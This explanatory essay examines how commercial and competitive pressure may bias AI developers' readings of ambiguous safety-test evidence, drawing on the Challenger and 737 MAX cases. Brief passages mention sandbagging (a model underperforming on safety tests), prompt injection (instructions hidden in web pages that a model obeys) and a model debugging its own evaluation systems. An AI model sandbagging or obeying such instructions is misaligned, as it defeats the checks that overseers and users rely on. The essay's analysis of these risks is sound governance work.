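# Commercial and competitive pressure on how AI developers read ambiguous safety evidence

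## How a test result becomes a release decision

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release. They run many of the tests themselves, interpret the results and decide whether to release the model. Many results are ambiguous, meaning that careful people could read them either as a sign of danger or as no cause for concern. The people who choose between these readings work for a company that earns money from the release and may lose customers to a rival while it waits. People in AI governance disagree about whether this pressure biases the company's interpretation.

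### Tests, thresholds and the people who decide

Developers mostly test for a short list of dangerous abilities. A safety framework is a developer's public statement of which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the non-profit evaluator METR, reviews the frameworks of twelve developers. The most common dangers they cover are that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, automate or strengthen cyberattacks, or do AI research at the level of a human expert. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that reduce the harm a model can do, such as filters on its answers, monitoring of users, limits on access and protection against theft. Nine frameworks also set conditions for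 holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Developers began publishing frameworks voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

Most developers define their thresholds in words rather than test scores. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it can give meaningful help to a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. No test measures "meaningful help" directly, so OpenAI first runs automated tests on every model in scope, each with a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. Staff write up the results for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can conclude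 that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean laboratory studies, outside testers or experts trying to draw out the dangerous ability. OpenAI describes the finding as a "holistic judgment", so the group considers the scores but isn't bound by them. If the model is over the threshold, the group then considers whether the planned safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

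The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The chief executive also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. A board committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. This is an ordinary way to run a company, but it means the person who makes the final decision on safety evidence is also responsible for revenue.

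The public gets a system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI has committed to disclosing the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for a major release, though it reserves the right to redact or summarise.

### Why the results are so often ambiguous

The clearest account of the problem comes from Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models. When it announced the third version of its safety framework in February 2026, the company reviewed its two and a half years of working with thresholds. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would be a clear event that it could present to governments and other companies as a reason to act. In practice, some models had plainly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed it.

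Anthropic's example was biology, where its models now pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly and easily. When models failed those tests, the result was informative, because a model that does not know the biology cannot teach it. A pass is much weaker evidence, since making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and a model can answer written questions well without being able to guide a novice through the laboratory work. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't give it a strong argument that the risk was high either. It called this the "zone of ambiguity".

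Anthropic sought better evidence by supporting an extensive wet-lab trial, a study using real laboratory work, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so the best evidence tends to describe a model the company has already superseded. This lag may not shrink. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that AI progress, now that models contribute to the company's own research, could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

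Low scores can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users keep finding new ways to get more out of it. It also lists "sandbagging" as a subject for research. This is when a model performs worse in a safety test than it would in real use, which would make the test of little use.

Anthropic took the cautious reading and switched on its stronger safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025 without having established that they were needed. This is evidence against the idea that developers always resolve doubt in favour of the product, but caution was fairly easy in this case because the safeguards, by Anthropic's own account, came at a reasonable cost and it still released the models. The company was much less confident about higher levels of capability, where it thought a developer acting alone might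 be unable to put in place the safeguards in its earlier policy.

### Three places where pressure can act

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe the stages of conventional risk management set out in existing standards. An organisation decides early on how much risk it will accept. Later it gathers information, estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and then compares the estimate with the criteria it set at the start. They also observe that AI safety practice often fits poorly with these methods and lacks a stable scientific consensus.

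Separating the stages is useful because pressure can act at different ones and leave different traces. It can affect what evidence a developer gathers, including which tests it runs, how hard it pushes the model, and whether it orders a slow study or settles for a quick one. OpenAI, for instance, explained its emphasis on automated tests, with occasional deeper checks, partly by the need to keep up with more frequent releases. Pressure can also affect how people interpret the evidence and how strong it must be to stop a release. In OpenAI's case, that required strength depends on what counts as "sufficiently" minimising a risk.

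An example with invented numbers shows how much room this leaves. Suppose that before testing, a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, or odds of 1 to 19. A test then gives a worrying result that is three times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. This multiplies the odds by three, to 3 to 19, which is a chance of 3 in 22, or about 14%. If the evaluator instead thinks the test is somewhat unreliable and treats the result as only 1.5 times as likely to come from a dangerous model, the odds become 1.5 to 19 and the chance is about 7%.

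If the company stops a release at 10%, the first evaluator stops this one and the second lets it through, though both saw the same result. The dividing line falls at a ratio of about 2.1, and it is hard to believe that anyone can reliably tell a 2 from a 3 when the evidence is ambiguous. The decision can change without anyone lying or hiding anything, just because someone finds the criticisms of the test a bit more persuasive than they would have on another day.

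A developer can also clear the model for release by keeping the more worrying reading, 14%, and raising the stopping point from 10% to 15%.

| Worrying results | How much likelier each is from a dangerous model | Chance that the model is dangerous | Decision if the stopping point is 10% | Decision if it is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 times | 14% | Stop | Release |
| One | 1.5 times | 7% | Release | Release |
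| Two | 3 times | 32% | Stop | Stop |
| Two | 1.5 times | 11% | Stop | Release |

The lower half of the table covers the choice of what evidence to gather. It assumes a second test, independent of the first, that comes out the same way. Even the evaluator who discounts both results now ends up above 10%. More evidence leaves less room for a convenient reading, which also gives a company that wants to release a reason to do without the second test. (The second test could of course have been reassuring. A company that skips it never finds out.)

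All of these routes to release look alike to an outsider, who sees a model on sale and a system card with a test result and a judgement that the risk was acceptable. Outsiders can't see how much weight the evaluator gave the result, or the stopping point unless the company wrote it down beforehand. OpenAI's framework does not give a percentage for the stopping point. Because outsiders lack this information, it is very hard to detect pressure in any one decision, and equally hard for an honest developer to prove that it resisted.

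### What a release is worth

The best public figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, and its later amendments. Anthropic took in $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) gives $4.73 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and about $11.6 billion for the second, which leaves roughly $17 billion for the third. American rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus but allow unaudited figures for part of a year, so all the 2026 figures are best treated as unaudited.

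Anthropic needs its next model to sell because its bills are very large relative to this revenue. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than four times Anthropic's revenue last quarter. The $104 billion net loss that made headlines matters less, since about $94 billion of it was a non-cash charge caused by the company becoming more valuable. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed, and that slower growth than it expects could strain its finances.

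The share sale went ahead on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The opening price valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his six co-founders held stakes worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to a Reuters calculation in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The structure Anthropic proposed for the listing would also give them 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. They could therefore outvote impatient shareholders, though delay would cost them a good deal personally.

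OpenAI is still private, and its figures are less certain. It ended November with about $50 billion in annualized revenue by its own measure, which adds a yearly projection of recent usage to subscription income. The figure is unaudited and comes from unnamed people cited in a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). OpenAI has delayed its own IPO to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It is meanwhile seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $30 billion it wanted in September at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more.

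For someone deciding on a release, how quickly the lead changes probably matters more than any of these totals. Anthropic pulled ahead in coding and productivity tools during 2026, but its growth slowed in the third quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, attributes the slowdown largely to a period when its models were weaker relative to rivals'. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, but by the end of November they had been flat for two months. OpenAI's November figure was nearly 20% below its internal forecast, a gap of roughly $12 billion a year. The people who spoke to the Journal blamed much of the slowdown on customers' lukewarm response to the next model, GPT-6.2. The advantage in growth therefore moved twice in about five months, although Anthropic still has the larger revenue.

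Some commercial pressure favours caution. Anthropic warned investors that a serious safety incident could damage its business, even if a competitor's model caused it. But that loss is uncertain, lies in the future and would be shared with the rest of the industry, whereas a company that delays a release bears the cost itself, in the current quarter. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He may well be sincere, but an executive could make the same promise sincerely without noticing that his reading of the evidence had shifted.

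There are three main views of this pressure. The first is that it distorts judgement. One way is through motivated reasoning, where people favour the conclusion they want, usually without noticing. Another is through what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalization of deviance, where a group comes to accept repeated departures from expected performance. The second view comes from defenders of competitor clauses, which appear in some safety frameworks and let a developer's duties depend on what its rivals do. They argue that adjusting to competitors is sound, because holding back does little good if others release the same capability anyway. Third, advocates of frequent release think developers resolve the doubt that testing leaves by putting models into use in small steps.

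## The case that pressure distorts judgement: NASA before Challenger

Much of the case that pressure distorts judgement rests on one accident. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had been finding damage to the seals in these joints since 1981 and had kept flying each time. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, traced those decisions through memos, test results and testimony.

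### How the damage became acceptable

Each booster was a stack of steel cases. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the cases, the second as a backup to the first, and a layer of putty shielded them from the burning fuel. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rubber.

Tests cast doubt on the design four years before the first flight. Thiokol had calculated that the joint would close under pressure, but in a 1977 test it opened by up to 0.052 inches, which loosened the seal. Thiokol doubted that this would cause serious trouble and scheduled no tests to check. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA that managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". He wrote two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed and sent up the management chain. The Commission found no reply to either memo.

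The shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, was the first to return with an eroded O-ring. Gas had worn away 0.053 inches of it. No later flight that returned had worse damage to a primary O-ring in a field joint, a joint assembled at the launch site. Yet nobody raised the erosion at the top-level review before the next launch.

By the end of 1982, further tests had persuaded Marshall that Ray was right that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened. Marshall reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning it had no dependable backup and its failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA's requirements called for a backup, so the programme needed a waiver, which it received in March 1983, less than a week before the next flight. Two managers later said the purpose was to let that flight go ahead. Michael Weeks, who signed the waiver, denied this and remembered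 the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had". Many managers went on treating the backup ring as dependable in all but the worst cases.

When a flight in February 1984 returned with two more eroded rings, Thiokol justified the next launch by calculating that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In the laboratory, a ring missing 0.095 inches had still held, which left a margin of about 5%. Until then the standard had been that gas should not reach the rings, but Thiokol's reasoning in effect allowed gas to erode them by up to 0.090 inches.

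The engineers also knew that their own tests were causing some of the damage. Before each flight, technicians checked the seals by blowing air into the joint, and the air left holes in the putty that could later let gas reach the rings. NASA raised the pressure of this check anyway, for a legitimate reason: at lower pressures, the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing.

In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far. Gas had blown past primary rings in both boosters, leaving soot behind them, and for the first time a secondary ring showed the effects of heat. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this more likely and that it might happen again on the next flight, but concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". Thiokol then tested the rubber. At 100°F a squeezed ring sprang back fast enough to stay in contact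 with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not recovered after ten minutes, when the test ended.

That June, engineers opened a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary ring had never sealed. It had eroded to a depth of 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the backup ring had started to erode too. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar to flying until someone had resolved the problem or justified going ahead. He waived it for six flights in a row. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the erosion analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the analysis for the field joints was also suspect. Mulloy's reply, like most of the explanations in this history, was plausible by itself. He said that the low-pressure check on that nozzle had passed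 a ring that could never have sealed, and that the stronger check would catch the next one.

### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) on the morning Challenger was due to launch. Thiokol's engineers met the afternoon before and agreed to advise against any launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F. Robert Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, presented this recommendation to Marshall on a conference call that evening.

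According to the Commission's record of the call, George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation, but added that he wouldn't launch against its advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that under such a limit the shuttle might not fly until April. Someone pointed out that gas had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so cold could hardly be the whole explanation. When Marshall asked Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's most insistent engineer, to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

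Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch with photographs and a sketch of the joint until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol rejoined the call, said the temperature data were inconclusive and recommended launching. Mulloy and his superior at Marshall did not tell officials higher in the launch chain about the dispute.

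Lund testified that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that it was ready to fly, but that evening "the roles kind of switched", and his team found itself trying to prove that the motor would fail. This reversed the burden of proof, from showing that a launch was safe before it could proceed to showing that it was unsafe before it could be stopped. The decision could therefore change without anyone reading the evidence differently, because inconclusive data meant no launch under the old rule and a launch under the new one.

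The new rule was also almost impossible to satisfy. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints held even on the morning of the disaster. An engineer who claimed to have proved that all the cold joints would fail would have been wrong about most of them.

### Vaughan's explanation and its critics

Diane Vaughan expected to write about misconduct when she began the work that led her to normalization of deviance. The Commission's report had left her with a picture of "amoral, calculating managers", she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She changed her mind in the National Archives, where she came to think that the investigators had misread the decisions of NASA's managers because they had not understood the managers' language. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she describes how tracing her own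 mistakes led her to mistakes in the documentary record.

Her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* describes a five-step cycle: a signal of danger appears, someone officially acknowledges it (for instance, by filing a problem report), engineers review the evidence, officials formally accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. At the next signal, reviewers compare the damage with what officials accepted last time rather than with the original design. Each step away from the design is therefore small, and no one has to approve the whole distance. NASA's vocabulary encouraged this. Reviewers asked whether an anomaly was "within the data base" of earlier flights, which grew each time a shuttle returned with a damaged ring.

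Vaughan denies that the managers knowingly broke NASA's rules, and she doesn't use "deviance" to mean misconduct. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* she calls the violations "alleged". When officials waived a requirement, for example, they had the authority to do so, followed NASA's procedure and wrote down their reasons. Mulloy understood a launch constraint as a duty to present the data at the next review and show that the earlier reasoning still held.

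Vaughan also thought that two features of NASA kept the cycle going. She called the first the culture of production. Cost and schedule had shaped the booster from the start, when Thiokol won the contract largely on price although NASA's evaluators had ranked its design last of four. By the 1980s nobody had to order people to trade some safety for schedule, because doing so was, in a line of Vaughan's that SuperSummary quotes, "normal and non-deviant for managers and engineers alike".

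The second was structural secrecy, large organisations' tendency to lose information as it moves between departments and up the hierarchy. AHRQ PSNet (2005), a patient-safety site run by the American health department, describes this as knowledge scattered among silos. After the cold launch of January 1985, an 18-page analysis of the O-rings had shrunk to one page, with no mention of temperature, by the time it reached the top-level review. NASA's chief engineer said afterwards that he would have insisted on a design change if he had known about the backup ring.

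The rival account is that people at Marshall and Thiokol knowingly took a serious risk. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, reports the Commission's conclusion that managers there and at Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Feynman described the decisions as "a kind of Russian roulette", in which NASA lowered its standards a little after each flight because it had got away with the last one. Vaughan rejected that comparison. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she wrote that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because the analysis of the damage and the flights that followed had convinced them that it was safe.

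The engineers' own words are hard to reconcile with her account of a shared belief that the boosters were safe. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order". That October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, opened a report with the word "HELP!" He came to believe that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. In December their colleague Brian Russell asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system while his team was still trying to solve it. When the Commission asked him why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, which apparently never heard about this one.

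But Boisjoly's testimony supports Vaughan as well. He said that the rings' behaviour in the first fraction of a second after ignition had been his "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances", and by normal he meant within the existing data base. So the engineer who fought hardest against the last launch had accepted the moving baseline for the earlier ones. Vaughan's theory explains well why so many competent people kept flying until January 1986. It explains the final night less well, because by then the engineers had noticed that they were leaving the data base and had advised against it. What changed the outcome was a displeased customer and a reversed burden of proof. (Mason, for his part, said that Marshall's remarks hadn't made much difference to him.)

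### What 24 safe flights were worth

The 24 successful flights Mulloy cited were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. Even if each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would be about 38% (0.96^24).

Feynman collected estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle. According to the 2026 forum post *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100.

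| Chance of disaster on each flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (management) | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 79% |
| 4% | 38% |
| 12% | 5% |

After 24 safe flights, someone who had first thought the two estimates equally likely would have given management's figure only a 56% chance of being right and the engineers' 44%. The flight record that made managers confident was weak evidence for choosing between the estimates, even though they differed by a factor of a thousand. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68.

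The flights gave better evidence than survival alone, because engineers could inspect the rings in the recovered boosters. On the night before the launch, however, the managers compared only the flights with damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights and found that all four flights at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

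That figure makes the pattern look somewhat cleaner than it was. The comparison works for the field joints, but the nozzle joints had been damaged in warm weather too. All four cold flights also came after NASA had raised the pressure of the air check, and the higher pressure was itself a cause of damage. A fairer test, using the Commission's data, includes only the fifteen flights after the increase. Field joints were damaged on all four cold flights and on two of the eleven warm ones, which would happen by chance about once in 90 times. An analyst at Thiokol could have done this calculation in a few minutes and given Boisjoly some of the numbers he lacked.

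*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), by the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, later used the full record to estimate the chance of a catastrophic joint failure. It put the risk at 13% or more at 31°F, the temperature of Challenger's joints, compared with about 2% at 60°F. The estimate for 31°F is uncertain because it extends the trend 22 degrees below the coldest flight on record. But even at a 13% risk, Challenger would have returned safely about seven times out of eight, and the managers could then have cited a 25th successful flight against the next warning.

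### Columbia, and the comparison with AI

NASA repeated much of this with the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth in 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing during launch. Foam had also broken off on earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat this as a maintenance matter. Vaughan describes a press conference a few days after the accident at which the programme manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam and discounted it as the cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it." The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers who wanted images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit had to prove that the situation was unsafe, the same reversal that Lund had described.

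The board's report drew heavily on the theory of normalization, but it isn't an independent check on the theory, because Vaughan worked for the board and wrote a chapter of the report. The stronger evidence is that the pattern recurred seventeen years later under different managers, which is difficult to blame on a few reckless individuals.

The best-known application of her concept to AI is about security. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (December 2025), Willison passed on an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and a model that reads it carries them out. Nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore such instructions, but companies still let models take consequential actions based on text from strangers. Rehberger argues that companies drop human checks over time because "it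 worked last time", mistaking a lack of successful attacks for security. The survival sum applies with more force here than it did to NASA, because attackers can wait for a target worth the effort.

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* extends the argument to testing models before release. Its main example is Anthropic's disclosure in February 2026 that, under time pressure, it had used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the systems evaluating that same model. Anthropic called this a risk it was "actively monitoring". The post compares this with NASA's acceptance of O-ring erosion, but a single disclosure can at most be the first step in Vaughan's cycle. Showing normalization would require evidence that later models went through the same process with less and less comment.

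A deeper difficulty with the comparison is that AI developers often have no fixed standard from which to measure drift. Thiokol's original design allowed for no erosion at all, so anyone who checked it could see how far NASA had moved by 1985. No specification sets how much knowledge of pathogens an AI model should have, or how often it may misbehave in a test, and Anthropic could not tell whether some of its models had crossed its own biology threshold. A developer could therefore drift a long way without leaving evidence that an investigator could trace. It is also harder to accuse a developer fairly, since a company that changes how it interprets its tests may simply have learned how reliable they are. The concept fits best where a developer wrote down a commitment in advance. In an example from the same post, Anthropic promised in 2023 to define the fourth level of its safety framework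 before training models at the third. By April 2026 it had models at the third level and, according to the post, had still not defined the fourth.

The source of the pressure differs too. NASA had a schedule and a budget to meet, but it was not trying to beat a rival to market. Thiokol could lose business to competitors, which gave it a reason to please NASA but also a reason for caution. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned that the company could lose the booster contract to a competitor unless it fixed the joint soon. Boeing was under more ordinary competitive pressure when it designed the 737 MAX, because a competitor was already selling the alternative.

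## The same case in a company with competitors: Boeing's 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both times, a faulty sensor had set off software that kept pushing the nose down. Boeing had added the software while updating an old design to compete with a more efficient aircraft from Airbus. This competition makes Boeing a closer parallel to an AI developer than NASA was.

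The most detailed account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. In places the staff argue a case against Boeing, but they quote its internal records at length and include several of its replies. The other main source is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel's members came from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator that had certified the aircraft.

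### An answer to Airbus

Airbus launched the A320neo in December 2010, promising up to 15% better fuel efficiency from new engines. Boeing was planning a completely new aircraft. In January 2011 the head of its airliner business told staff he saw no compelling business case for putting new engines on the 737. That spring the chief executive of American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, warned Boeing that he was about to order hundreds of planes from Airbus. By the end of August Boeing had launched a 737 with new engines, which became the MAX. One analyst put the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

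Boeing also promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could move to the MAX without training in a flight simulator. Under its December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would take at least $1 million off the price of each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the clause could cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

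Avoiding simulator training became a design objective. In 2013 managers rejected a backup airspeed indicator partly because it might have led to simulator training. In July 2014 Boeing announced that pilots would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA ruled on the question. An AI developer that announces a release date before it has finished testing puts itself in a similar position, because delaying the release over a worrying result would then mean breaking a promise.

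The schedule was also tight, and managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012, Boeing saved money by cutting 2,000 hours of work from one set of electronics tests.

### MCAS as a chain of judgements

The new engines were larger, and the 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing designed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air grew too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to bring the nose down.

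Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and for conditions that airline flights rarely meet. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the most it could move the stabilizer from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. The chair of the Joint Authorities Technical Review said a "relatively benign system" had become "a much more aggressive system".

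The MAX had two sensors to measure the angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. The sensors are on the outside of the aircraft near the nose, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. The House committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

Boeing had judged that a false activation of MCAS was not hazardous enough to require a backup for its single sensor. This hazard rating worked much like a capability threshold in an AI developer's safety framework, since a higher rating would have obliged Boeing to add protection. After expanding MCAS in 2016, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts failed, as it acknowledged to the FAA in December 2018. An AI developer must likewise decide whether to repeat its tests whenever it improves a model it has already tested.

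The rating depended in turn on an assumption about pilots. Boeing expected a crew to take a false activation for a runaway stabilizer, a fault that pilots already knew how to handle, and to respond within about four seconds. This assumption came from FAA guidance, but the international panel found no studies that supported the guidance. If pilots were that quick, a false activation was manageable and one sensor would do. If they were much slower, a single broken sensor could destroy the aircraft, which FAA guidance said should never happen. (The FAA wrote the passage that the committee quotes for smaller aircraft, but the committee treats the principle as general.)

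In a simulator session in November 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and found the result "catastrophic", because it was too late to stop the aircraft from going too fast. From July 2015, this result appeared in at least six versions of an internal Boeing document, next to a typical reaction time of about four seconds.

The evidence was ambiguous because the slow pilot could have been a rare exception or a sign that many airline crews would also react too slowly, and the crash risk depended heavily on which it was. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a faulty sensor set off MCAS once in every million flights. If one crew in a hundred reacted too slowly, MCAS would cause a crash once in 100 million flights. That would add little to the worldwide average at the time, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review gives as one fatal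 airliner crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. But if one crew in three was too slow, MCAS would cause a crash once in 3 million flights, roughly doubling the average risk.

Nobody could tell from the typical reaction time which was right, because the danger came from the slowest crews. More simulator sessions with ordinary airline pilots might have settled the question, if they had also reproduced the alarms that a broken sensor would trigger. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, later found that Boeing had never tested the combined effect of those alarms.

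### How Boeing handled the warnings

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" (AOA stands for angle of attack). The MAX still entered service with MCAS depending on one sensor.

The issue came up again in June 2016, when a test pilot found that MCAS was counteracting his attempts to adjust the stabilizer. The same engineer asked for a closer look. Another engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, unless a pilot fought MCAS and over time ended up with the aircraft badly out of balance. This is close to what happened on both flights that crashed.

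Participants in a review meeting on 22 June considered what a false sensor reading would do. They concluded that other systems would also react to the failure, that MCAS was "small in comparison", and that Boeing did not need to redesign it. According to the minutes, the planned changes were too minor to require further flight tests. Boeing later told the House committee that a group of experts and pilots had considered the problem and decided that crews could manage it with well-understood techniques.

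That is a serious defence, because it means that competent people considered the warnings. But those people relied on the same assumption about pilots that the 2012 session had put in doubt, and "small" described MCAS better before March than after it.

Chief project engineer Michael Teal, who had approved the enlarged MCAS, told the committee's staff that he hadn't known about the single sensor, the repeated activation or the ten-second result. He had relied on the programme's engineers. So a senior manager who had the power to change the design never had to choose between the two readings.

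Vaughan's normalization of deviance explains less about Boeing than about NASA, because Boeing had no series of flights with damage to get used to before the MAX entered service.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees, known as authorized representatives, do certification work on its behalf. They are supposed to put the interests of the FAA and the public first, but they work for the manufacturer. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It at first kept control of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated approval of one in December. In January 2017 it rejected the latest draft of the other because of errors, and at the same time left Boeing to approve the corrected version. The FAA certified the aircraft in March.

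Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives in 2016. Of those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the House committee. The survey is good evidence that the pressure was common, but staff with grievances may have been more likely to reply, or frightened staff less likely. Those who felt pressure also may not have given in to it.

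The committee judged that representatives had failed to act in the FAA's interests in four instances on the MAX, though it accepts that not every instance broke the rules. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second result. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, but the rules did not require Boeing to share the result.

The international panel reported the same pressure, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). The panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX and that they knew too little about MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2019). It took no position on whether delegation is a good idea in general.

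Moving the work back to the FAA might not have been enough. In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49% of respondents believed safety concerns would go unaddressed, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason for not reporting them. Evaluators placed inside AI companies could face the same problem if their own managers were reluctant to back them.

### Between the crashes

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for dealing with a runaway stabilizer to the flight manual. The order didn't mention MCAS, although an earlier draft had. Boeing explained the software to airlines a few days later, once they had started asking about it.

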